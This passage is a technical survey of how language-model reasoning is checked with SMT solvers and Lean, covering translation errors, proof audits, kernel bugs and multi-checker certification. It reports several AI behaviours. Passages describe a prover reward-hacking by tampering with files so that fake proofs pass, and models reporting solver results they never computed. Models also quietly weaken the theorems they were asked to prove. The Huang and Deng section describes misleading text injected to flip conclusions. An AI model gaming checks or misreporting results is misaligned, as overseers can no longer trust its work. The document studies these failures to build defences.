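Training with a checker takes a lot of computation because the checker has to examine every attempt. Kim and Yun gave Lean 15 seconds per proof. Results were worst with a 5-second limit, since even fairly simple proofs often ran out of time and earned no reward. A 30-second limit sometimes gave worse results than 10 or 15 seconds, perhaps because shorter limits favour short, direct proofs.

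Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, trained models on 4.84 million labelled Lean programs to predict Lean's verdict. Their best combination predicted it correctly for 87.8% of proofs and processed 4.2 times as many per second as 64 copies of Lean running in parallel. Mixing its predictions with real verdicts when training a prover shortened each training step by about 31%. The resulting prover solved 62.2% of miniF2F problems with one attempt and 72.4% with 32 attempts, compared with 62.4% and 71.3% for a prover trained only on real verdicts.

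A learned checker can also judge proofs in plain language. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a model writes each step of a proof in both English and Lean, and Lean's verdicts become labels for the English steps. If a step fails for a purely formal reason, such as a syntax error, another model call tries to repair it once and classifies the failure, so that a sound English step doesn't get a wrong label. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these labels beat one trained on PRM800K, a collection of reasoning steps labelled by people, on four of five benchmarks, with gains of 14.4 points in labelling steps on the project's own benchmark and more than 9 points on two others. The trained model doesn't use Lean when it judges a proof, so the steps it accepts aren't guaranteed to be valid.

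## What goes wrong when reasoning is translated for the solver?

A solver checks the formula it receives, not the sentence the model wrote, and the same model usually writes both. In LORIS, the system that searches for loop invariants, about one formalized step in six didn't match the model's prose.

### Two kinds of translation error

Suppose a club's rules state that only members may vote, and the model is reasoning about a person called Dana. A correct translation for Z3 is:

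```
(declare-const member Bool)
(declare-const vote Bool)
(assert (=> vote member))
```

The last line means "if Dana may vote, then Dana is a member". If the model writes `votes` instead of `vote` there, Z3 prints an error because `votes` is undeclared. This is a syntax error. The program can return the message to the model, which can correct the spelling before Z3 checks any reasoning.

If the model writes `(=> member vote)`, which means that every member may vote, Z3 reports no error because the formula is legal. But the formula has the wrong meaning, which changes the verdict on two steps.

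| Step | Valid? | Verdict with the correct rule | Verdict with the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana is a member, so Dana may vote | no | rejected | accepted |
| Dana may vote, so Dana is a member | yes | accepted | rejected |

With the rule reversed, the solver accepts a flawed step and rejects a sound one. For the sound step, Z3 returns a counterexample in which Dana votes without being a member. The club's rules exclude that case, but the message looks the same as a real counterexample, so a model that relies on it will change a correct step.

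Translations can also be incompatible even when each is correct. Brunello and colleagues give three formalizations of "Every student passed some exam". One treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam, another treats it as a single property of the student, and the third adds grades. If the model uses the single property for this sentence and the relation for its next step, "Ann is a student, so there is an exam that Ann passed", the solver can't connect the two and rejects a valid step. Many systems therefore give the model a fixed vocabulary, which prevents this mismatch but doesn't stop the model from reversing a rule.

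### Both errors in students' proofs

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these errors occur in student proofs from a university linear algebra course. A language model turned each step into a Lean statement, and a second model tried to prove it. Experts then judged all 137 proofs step by step.

Of 1,038 correct steps, the system translated 18 unfaithfully and wrongly rejected 40 of the other 1,020. Those rates are low, but proofs averaged about 8.5 steps, and the system reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs. Some of the 40 rejections happened because the prover failed on a true statement. Others happened because the proof left out details that a human reader would fill in. For instance, a student might write P = UΣV without giving the matrix sizes, and the translator could then treat the symbols as real numbers.

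The Lean statement didn't match the student's meaning for 22 of the 117 wrong steps (19%), compared with 2% of the correct ones. The most common cause was a small slip by the student, such as a forgotten transpose that leaves two matrices with incompatible sizes. A faithful Lean version of that step doesn't compile. The program responded to compile errors by having the model try again, so the model added the transpose, despite instructions to preserve the student's mistakes. Lean then checked a step that the student hadn't written. Repairing compile errors can therefore hide errors in the reasoning.

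When the translation was faithful, only one wrong step got through. The program had classified it as a restatement of a known fact and never sent it to Lean.

### Contract clauses and missing assumptions

Legal text is hard to translate because it leaves a great deal unstated. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five models clauses from non-disclosure agreements, each paired with a claim. The models had to decide whether the clause implies the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

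The researchers first relabelled part of an existing dataset using the strict test that a solver applies. They changed 109 labels, 89 of them to "open". For example, one clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed. Many readers would accept the claim that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but this follows only if the agreement states the purpose. Two annotators applying the strict test agreed on 81% of the labels, so the accuracy figures below are somewhat uncertain.

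They compared four designs on 610 pairs:

1. The model answers directly, using the annotators' guidelines.
2. The model answers directly, using the detailed instructions written for translation.
3. The model translates the pair into logic, and its prompt tells it to run the solver and report the result, but the model produces the result itself.
4. The model translates the pair into logic, and Z3 computes the result.

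The table averages the published figures for the five models. The last two columns are shares of all pairs.

| Design | Accuracy | Open claims accepted as following | Claims that follow, marked as open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, guidelines | 63.7% | 21.2% | 4.9% |
| Direct answer, detailed instructions | 55.1% | 28.4% | 2.3% |
| Translation, model reports the result | 68.0% | 10.7% | 13.4% |
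| Translation, Z3 computes the result | 54.1% | 7.4% | 17.4% |

Compared with the first design, Z3 accepted about a third as many unsupported claims but rejected more than three times as many good ones. Many of these rejections happened because the formula left out an obvious assumption, and the solver couldn't reach the conclusion without it.

Faulty code also lowered the score. After up to three rounds of correction with the error messages, all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's Z3 programs were usable, but 23.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 28.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's were not. The study apparently counted these as wrong answers. If they were excluded, DeepSeek's accuracy with Z3 would be about 59% instead of 45%.

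The models also made the opposite error of adding axioms that the text doesn't contain. The prompt asked them to write down assumptions that the contract setting implies, and they sometimes invented some. For a clause about returning materials on request, one translation added axioms about permissions and about duties that outlast the agreement. A missing axiom usually makes the checker too strict, but an invented one can make it accept a claim that doesn't follow. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Since Z3's logic is sound, the 7.4% of pairs where it accepted an open claim must come from bad translations or bad labels.

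The third design had the best accuracy, but the model often reported that the claim followed or was contradicted when running Z3 on its formulas gave "open". The rate of these false reports ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen if we leave out pairs without valid code. The researchers call this scope laundering. The models were probably answering from their ordinary reading of the clause, which was often right, and presenting the answer as a solver's result. The surrounding program therefore has to run the solver and insert the output itself, because text from the model that looks like solver output isn't evidence that a solver ran.

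### Translating back

One remedy is to translate the formula back into English and then into logic again, and test whether the two formulas are equivalent. An SMT solver can check equivalence by looking for a case where one formula is true and the other false. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

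The formulas agreed at first for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law. When they disagreed, a model identified the first of the three translations that had gone wrong, and the system repaired it and redid the later ones. After up to three rounds, agreement reached 79% to 86%. GPT-5.2 diagnosed errors poorly. It blamed the first translation nearly every time, mostly because the prompt told it to examine the translations in order. With Claude diagnosing and GPT-5.2 doing everything else, agreement rose to 91% on traffic law and 95% on wildlife law.

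But the two formulas can agree even when both misstate the law. In the club example, the reversed rule translates back as "All members may vote", and that sentence translates into the same reversed formula. The check passes because it compares only the formulas, not the original sentence. An error in the first translation goes unnoticed whenever the next two are accurate. The researchers mention that errors shared by both formulas escape, but sharing an error doesn't take two separate mistakes.

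The small human evaluation fits this. An expert who didn't know the solver's verdicts judged the first formalization of each of 25 rules. It was faithful for 13 of the 14 rules that passed, but also for 8 of the 11 that failed, so most of the failures came from later translations. The other four formalizations each had one detail wrong. With so few rules, the difference between the groups could be chance. Amrollahi and colleagues also had a separate language model compare each original rule with its English back-translation. Across all their repair experiments, it found a serious mismatch for 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed, so a failed round trip at least suggests that the rule is hard to translate. Comparing the back-translation directly with the original, as HERMES does, would catch the reversed rule if the model making the comparison noticed the difference.

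### Sampling several translations

Another way to catch a translation error is to translate the original sentence several times and compare the results. Suppose a model mistranslates "only members may vote" as "all members may vote" in 30% of its attempts. Five independent translations would all be wrong only 0.2% of the time, and when only some are wrong, the results disagree. If the model makes the same mistake every time, though, the translations all agree and the comparison misses the error.

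Hall and Eiers used this test in VERIMED to find ambiguous requirements for the hemodialysis machine. They drew five formalizations of each of the 64 requirements and used Z3 to test every pair for equivalence. Twelve requirements (19%) produced more than one meaning. For example, two requirements set thresholds for blood flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", which leaves it unclear which applies at exactly 200. Z3 found that the formalizations disagreed at that value. A model then used such counterexamples to rewrite the ambiguous requirements, for example by stating whether a range includes its endpoint. After the rewrite, all 12 produced a single meaning.

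The rewritten text may still not have the intended meaning, because the model may have chosen the wrong side of the boundary. VERIMED therefore passes it to a person for review.

Checking that the formulas don't contradict each other is a weak test of a translation. In one experiment, Hall and Eiers put one deliberate fault at a time into the requirements, such as reversing what the machine must do when the dialysis fluid is too cold. All 64 faulty sets were free of contradictions. Comparing each altered formula with the original revealed 63 of the faults, but a reasoning system has no trusted original to compare with.

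### Numerical and vacuity checks

A program can find some translation errors without a second translation. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, added two checks of this kind to their system for translating mathematical formulas into Lean. The numerical check evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points and flags the statement if the values differ. The vacuity check replaces a statement's conclusion with a meaningless one and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other and would therefore prove anything.

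They combined these with two language-model checks and compared the result with a single judgment from GPT-5.5.

| Statements | Wrong share of accepted statements, GPT-5.5 | Same, all checks | Correct statements flagged, GPT-5.5 | Same, all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Graduate mathematics | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

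The lower error rates came with many more false alarms, which would lead to unnecessary repairs in a loop that asks the model to fix everything the checker flags. The numerical check raised no false alarms on the last two sets. All 76 of its flags on the graduate statements and all 85 on ProofNet marked real defects, often in the original English statement. But the check applies only to statements that a program can evaluate, and it can miss errors outside the sampled points.

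The vacuity check caught an error that all the language-model judges missed. The source lists certain zeros of a function in order of absolute value, but the Lean version lists them by real part. No list can satisfy that assumption, because some of the zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0. Lean accepted a proof of the statement, but it would have accepted a proof of anything from the same assumptions.

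Lean never proves a false statement, so in a step-by-step loop the numerical check would mainly save a prover from wasted attempts. A numerical failure can't show whether the translation or the step itself is false. The vacuity check would matter for steps that Lean has already accepted.

### One small theorem for each step

When Lean rejects a complete formal proof written by a model, the argument may be wrong, the translation may misstate it, or the prover may have failed to prove something true. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) makes the cause easier to identify by deriving separate small theorems, called gaps, from each step of a written solution.

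A language model first rewrites the solution in a structured notation that preserves its steps. Further processing makes hidden variables and assumptions explicit. A program then goes through the steps, listing what is known at each point. Suppose a solution assumes x > 0, states that x² > 0, and concludes that 1/x² > 0. The first gap to prove is x² > 0, given x > 0. The second is 1/x² > 0, given x > 0 and x² > 0. The program adds x² > 0 to the known facts even if the first gap remains unproved, so one failure doesn't block the rest. A step with several parts can produce several gaps.

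They applied this to 3,015 exercises from a textbook of mathematical analysis and obtained 26,116 gaps. Each gap comes with a proof that Lean accepts, so when a model fails to prove one, the failure is due to the model. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, the best of three specialized provers, proved 35.4% of the gaps with eight attempts at each, and 4.3% of the exercises as whole theorems. On a sample of 280 gaps, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 87.9%. On the matching whole exercises, GPT-5.6-sol proved 21.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 proved 13.9%.

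A loop that treated "not proved" as "wrong" would therefore reject about 65% of these sound steps with the specialized prover and 12% with the stronger models. Even at 12%, if failures were independent, only about a third of correct solutions with the average of 8.7 gaps would pass every check. Trying to prove the negation as well, as HERMES does, helps to separate prover failures from other errors, because a proof of the negation means that the argument or the translation is wrong. Xie and colleagues supply the earlier facts and a checked translation, so their benchmark doesn't measure how often a real loop would mistranslate a step or miss an invalid one.

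### When translation is worth its cost

*Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared plain reasoning on logic problems with translating the problems for a solver. Each model had one attempt per problem, with no repair or voting. If a translation was invalid, the program chose an answer at random.

On three standard benchmarks, strong models from 2025 such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored almost the same with and without the solver, with an average difference below one point for each model. The solver's effect on weaker models varied widely. Qwen3-32B gained 4.8 points on ProofWriter with the solver, while GPT-5-nano fell from 98.8% to 45.0%. Very small models mostly failed to write valid formulas. Larger ones wrote valid formulas that sometimes had the wrong meaning, often because they defined the same property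 twice under different names.

The researchers then generated problems that need up to 17 steps of deduction. Each row of the table covers 300 problems, each with the answer true, false or undetermined.

| Steps needed | Plain reasoning | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

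The paper's headline figures of 62.2% and 76.7% are ratios of the accuracy in the last row to the accuracy in the first. On the longest problems, in the last row, plain reasoning got 36% and the solver 57% of the 181 with a true or false answer right. Both did very well when the answer was "undetermined", which raised their overall scores. A solver tends to give that answer when a translation has lost a link in the chain, so much of its drop in accuracy at greater depth probably comes from failing to confirm sound conclusions.

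Irrelevant rules and facts hurt plain reasoning more than reasoning with the solver. As the researchers added more of them to problems with 6 to 9 steps, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.0% for plain reasoning and from 86.7% to 83.7% with the solver. Adding copies of existing facts with other people's names had no clear effect on either method.

These results probably overstate how much the solver helps. The researchers built each problem from logical formulas and then turned it into English, so a clean translation back into logic always exists, and they describe the gains as an upper bound. On the other hand, they discarded problems on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's, which probably removed some problems that plain reasoning would have got wrong.

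A model makes more reasoning errors as a deduction gets longer, and more translation errors when the conclusion depends on more sentences. Translation is therefore most useful for long deductions from short, explicit statements, by a model that reliably writes valid formulas. It barely improved the accuracy of strong models on deductions of five steps or fewer. In the contract study, it made four of the five models less accurate than answering directly, but it reduced the number of unsupported claims accepted. That may be worthwhile when accepting an unsupported claim does more damage than rejecting a supported one. Models released since then make fewer errors per step, so a solver probably now starts to help only on deductions longer than five steps.

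## Does an accepted proof establish the claim?

Translation errors in single steps matter less when the model writes the whole argument in a proof assistant such as Lean. A misstated intermediate lemma may be useless or impossible to prove, but Lean accepts the final theorem only if the proved lemmas lead to it. A person then has to compare only the final theorem's formal statement with the intended claim. A system that checks steps of ordinary prose needs a faithful translation of every step.

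Suppose that a model has written such a proof and Lean has accepted it. The claim can still be unproved for any of these reasons:

- The formal statement differs from the claim.
- The statement looks right, but it uses a definition that is empty (true of nothing) or that the model has altered.
- The proof depends on an assumption that nobody has proved.
- The checker has a bug.
- The closing summary goes beyond what Lean accepted.

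### Four questions for a Lean proof

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena, a project that helps mathematicians learn Lean, responded with a guide to judging such code, particularly when an AI wrote it. The guide, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), has four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
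2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

The guide illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No proof of it could compile, which would expose the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone added the condition that a, b and c are all odd. Then aⁿ + bⁿ is even and cⁿ is odd, so the two can't be equal. Lean would accept that one-line proof, but nearly all of Fermat's theorem would remain unproved.

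Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code that Xena counted, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume it did.

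Comparing the statements can take a lot of work. A recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that every such group appears on a known list. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. According to the guide, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The proof is good evidence against some errors. If the code defined the wrong group in place of one on the list, the real group would be missing and the theorem would be false. But the proof is no evidence against a definition so loose that extra groups satisfy it, because that error would make the theorem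 easier to prove.

Models also change the statement they were asked to prove. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes proofs of research problems in ordinary language. *QED* reports that models sometimes strengthened an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved only a special case, and then presented the result as the original theorem. The system therefore uses a separate model call to compare the stated problem word by word with the original. In one configuration, the system's checks accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. With so few cases, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as about 16%.

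The second question can be hard to answer for large proofs. Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, but the code compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling also runs code from the files, which could in principle delete data or interfere with the check, so the author used a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can do.

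### When acceptance is the reward

Reinforcement learning makes these gaps more serious, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. (Cao and colleagues avoided this problem with their checked chains of thought, since their reward ignores the solver's verdicts.) Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports a clear case from the Chinese company Meituan. The researchers were training a prover with 560 billion parameters and rewarded a proof if the file compiled and the target theorem matched the original. Around the 80th training step, the pass rate jumped.

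The tests allowed changes to the rest of the file. A prover needs to make some changes, such as adding its own lemmas, but the model had learned to alter what surrounded the theorem so that a fake proof passed. The researchers then wrote a program that parses each file and checks its structure for such changes. They added it to the reward and resumed training from step 80. The table shows how many proofs of 1,024 training problems passed as the researchers added each test.

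| Tests passed | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Compiles, and the theorem matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Also passes the structural inspection | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Under the old reward, 71% of the proofs that passed the original tests were fakes. With the repaired reward, the pass rate on those tests fell by 29 points, but the model wrote 74% more valid proofs. Fakes still made up 29% of the proofs that passed them, perhaps because training resumed from a model that was already producing fakes.

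The inspection works on the source text, so it may miss kinds of tampering that its designers didn't foresee. A stronger defence is to fix the statement in a separate file that the model can't edit and that imports only a trusted library. After compilation, a program such as Lean's `comparator` checks the proved theorem and the definitions it depends on against that file.

### An audit of assumptions

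Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those its lemmas use. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms. If a proof contains the placeholder `sorry`, the list has an extra entry for it. Searching the text of the proof for `sorry` is quicker but less reliable.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the full audit on every proof that compiled in their experiments. Some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's proofs of PutnamBench problems compiled and passed the text search but depended on the placeholder. With 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed 4 proofs from the results of plain sampling and 11 from those of a tree search. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19. The tree search solved only 26 of the 659 problems in 32 attempts with a different prover, so 11 false successes would badly distort a comparison. The tree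 search used the number of compiled proofs to decide where to look next, so false successes could also have misdirected it, though Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the higher counts to the search.

### A bug in Lean's kernel

An audit of assumptions relies on the kernel, the small program that checks Lean's completed proofs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The kernel accepted the disproof, which contained no placeholder, even though it was wrong.

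Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained the cause a week later in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The kernel skipped a check on one kind of data type definition. The part of Lean that reads ordinary files does perform this check, so only a file whose code sends definitions straight to the kernel could exploit the bug. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which anything follows, and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a patched version the same day.

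Kumar's file had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but the week-old version that Kumar used had a different one, and the disproof exploited both. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because it had copied that part of the official design. A second checker therefore protects against a bug only if its code is independent and up to date. In the release note, Lean's developers (2026) advised anyone checking possibly dishonest proofs to update nanoda as well.

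Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that a well-designed kernel doesn't need to store complete proofs for other programs to recheck, and that storing them uses a lot of memory. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that a cybersecurity AI from OpenAI had helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. People were deliberately looking for these mistakes, so the result shows that a second checker can stop a false proof, but not that one has done so in practice. Later Lean release notes also describe kernel bugs that affect proof checking with `comparator` unless an external checker runs too.

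Some bugs lie outside the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a fault in a text-handling function that made Lean display a nonsensical proof as checked. This is another reason to recheck proofs in a separate program.

By October, Lean came with four additional checkers and a command that runs them all. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude models wrote under close human supervision. A formal proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular. A compiler bug could also introduce errors into the compiled program, so the developers made a Rust version, called con-ron, and proved that it follows the same checking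 algorithm.

Even a perfect checker would be worthless if Lean's logic contradicted itself. Earlier work showed that the logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent after adding the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals (infinite sizes whose existence the standard axioms can't prove). Bresolin and Mamino (2026) go further in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proving that Lean and this extended set theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

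### The checks on the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. The proof had 17 million lines, far too many for a person to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, after working through Xena's four questions (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

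| Question | What the communities did |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Used the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib |
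| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

The exported file contains only data, so hidden code in Alpöge's source files couldn't interfere with the checkers. A bug like the one in the Collatz disproof could survive an export, but using several checkers protected against that too.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), published on the day of the release, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the 62-gigabyte exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads, and a newer version of con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time had declined to check it because they didn't support one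 of its definitions. Like an SMT solver's "unknown", this wasn't a verdict against the proof.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to check. Mathlib defines it in one line, which says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Mathlib already contained everything that line refers to. Few new theorems have statements this short that experts have already vetted, so comparing the formal statement with the claim will usually take more human work.

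### From the verdict to the reader

A language model can still misreport a certified verdict to the reader. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested this last stage in isolation. They gave five small open models a question about whether a property holds, a logical formula, and the solver's verdict on the formula. The test was by negation, so "unsat" meant that the property held and "sat" that it failed. The model only had to restate the verdict and draw the conclusion. The formulas had 8 or 10 variables, so a program could confirm every verdict independently, and every wrong conclusion came from the model's report.

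With a neutral prompt, four models always drew the right conclusion, and Llama-3.1-8B made 4 errors in 240 cases. The researchers then added misleading text supporting the opposite conclusion, either inside the formula or in a note beside the verdict. They also tried a stricter prompt that warned the model not to trust the formula or the notes.

| Condition | Wrong conclusions |
|---|---|
| Misleading text, ordinary prompt | 61% (295 of 480) |
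| Misleading text, stricter prompt | 14% (68 of 480) |
| Text written to counter the stricter prompt, two versions | 43% and 22% |

In 57% of the wrong answers under the ordinary prompt, the model restated the verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion from it. A program that checked only the restated verdict would miss all of these errors. Resistance to one kind of pressure didn't carry over to another. In a separate test, when a user claimed to have worked out the opposite answer by hand, Llama-3.1-8B contradicted the verified verdict 62% of the time and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B never did. But gpt-oss-20B was the most vulnerable to the misleading text, drawing the wrong conclusion 91% of the time.

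Huang and Deng prove that a program can catch every inverted conclusion only if it can work out the right conclusion from the verdict. Such a program could print the conclusion itself, which would eliminate this kind of error if the formula translates the question faithfully.

The 61% comes from deliberate attacks on small models, so it doesn't estimate how often models misreport solver results in normal use. The researchers didn't test the strongest models. But models also misreport results without being attacked, as with the cube problem in Cao and colleagues' study and in the contract study, where models reported solver results without running the solver.

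Printing the conclusion works for a yes-or-no question. A program can't generate a paper's introduction from Lean's verdict, but it can print the exact theorem Lean accepted, and the axioms it depends on, next to the model's summary. Readers of the paper on Lech's conjecture would then see Corollary 5.4.

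## What can a checker of steps not tell the model?

A checker can show that a step is valid, but not whether it brings the model closer to its goal. Suppose a model is solving x² = 5x − 6. It multiplies both sides by x, replaces x² with 5x − 6, and gets x³ = 19x − 30. Repeating this gives x⁴ = 65x − 114 and then x⁵ = 211x − 390. Each equation follows from the earlier ones, so an SMT solver accepts every step, yet the model could continue forever without finding that x is 2 or 3. Rewriting the first equation as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 would lead to the solutions, but the solver would accept that step just as it accepts the others.

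A valid step can also lose information. The number −5 satisfies x³ = 19x − 30 but not the original equation, so a model that kept only its latest equation could no longer prove the answer.

In a proof assistant, a valid step can lead to a dead end. To prove 1 + 5 ≤ 4 + 3, a tactic can replace the goal with two smaller ones, 1 ≤ 4 and 5 ≤ 3. Lean accepts the tactic because together they imply the original goal. But 5 ≤ 3 is false, and Lean lists it as an open goal without indicating that it is false. Seeing the current state helps the model only if it can recognize that the goal is false, which is usually harder than in this example.

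### When the checker returns no answer

Sometimes the checker gives the model no verdict because it runs out of time. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, had three language models write programs for 100 kinds of scheduling, routing and packing problem. Some programs did their own search, and others used a constraint solver called CP-SAT. For every model and every kind of program, the most common failure was a run that gave no answer within 256 seconds, and nearly all of these were timeouts. The researchers also dropped 2,012 of the 4,577 test cases from their main comparison because their reference solver couldn't settle them in that time. A timeout doesn't reveal whether the model's formalization is wrong, correct but slower than necessary, or already as fast as the problem allows.

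Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A theorem prover can still verify particular cases if someone supplies a measure, a whole number that is never negative and falls with every repetition. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) includes a function that takes two whole numbers, a and b, and replaces them with 3a and 2b for as long as 0 < a < b. The ratio b/a shrinks by a third each time, so the function must stop. The built-in analysis of the paper's prover, ACL2s, couldn't prove this. The open model gpt-oss-120b found a suitable measure, 3b/a rounded down, in two of 20 attempts. Since 3b/a falls by b/a each time, which is more than 1, the rounded value also falls.

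The prover may fail to prove that a correct measure decreases, so Medley and Manolios have it look for a counterexample after each failure. If it finds one, the measure is wrong. Otherwise the model gets the prover's error report, which doesn't show whether the measure is wrong or the prover failed to prove a correct one.

Lean can also reject a sound argument because the model hasn't connected it to the library. *From Sorry to QED* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that uses the fundamental theorem of calculus, which relates a function to the integral of its derivative. A mathematician would just cite the theorem, but in Lean the model first has to prove that the derivative is continuous, measurable and integrable on the interval, and find the library lemmas for each. The model in the example had the right argument but not these details. If the library lacks a result the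 proof needs, the model has to prove that too.

Some questions have no formal counterpart. Lean can check that a lemma implies a theorem, but not that the lemma is easier to prove. It also can't determine whether an approach is worth another hour of work, or whether an argument explains why a result is true. People can grade work on problems that are hard to formalize, but *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, points out that human judgments are subjective and that grading must be repeated for every new system.

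### A graph of goals

If the checker can't supply direction, it has to come from somewhere else. In Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, it comes from a language model that plans the proof and a program that keeps track of the plan. LEAP uses only a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and handles each goal as follows:

1. The model writes an argument in English, translates it into Lean and revises it using Lean's error messages.
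2. If this fails, the model proposes smaller lemmas and writes a Lean proof of the goal that uses them. Only the lemmas may contain the placeholder `sorry`, so Lean can check that they really do imply the goal.
3. A separate model call judges whether the lemmas are relevant, easier than the goal and likely to lead to a proof.
4. If the plan passes, the program adds it to a graph and starts on the lemmas. If a branch fails, the program goes back and tries another plan.

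A goal can have several plans and needs only one to succeed, but a plan succeeds only if all of its lemmas are proved. The graph also stores each proved lemma so that other branches can use it.

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on 30 easier and 30 harder olympiad-style problems. The table shows what share of each set Gemini solved in different setups.

| What Gemini 3.1 Pro did | Easier 30 | Harder 30 |
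|---|---|---|
| Wrote 128 independent proofs | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| The same, with a correct English proof in the prompt | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Wrote one proof and revised it up to 20 times with Lean's messages | 36.6% | – |
| Planned and revised, without sharing lemmas between branches | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| Used the full LEAP system | 83.3% | 56.7% |

LEAP solved 42 of the 60 problems (70%), compared with 7 for the 128 independent proofs. (The paper gives the starting point as under 10%, which fits the average single attempt, at about 2.4%, better than the 7 problems out of 60.)

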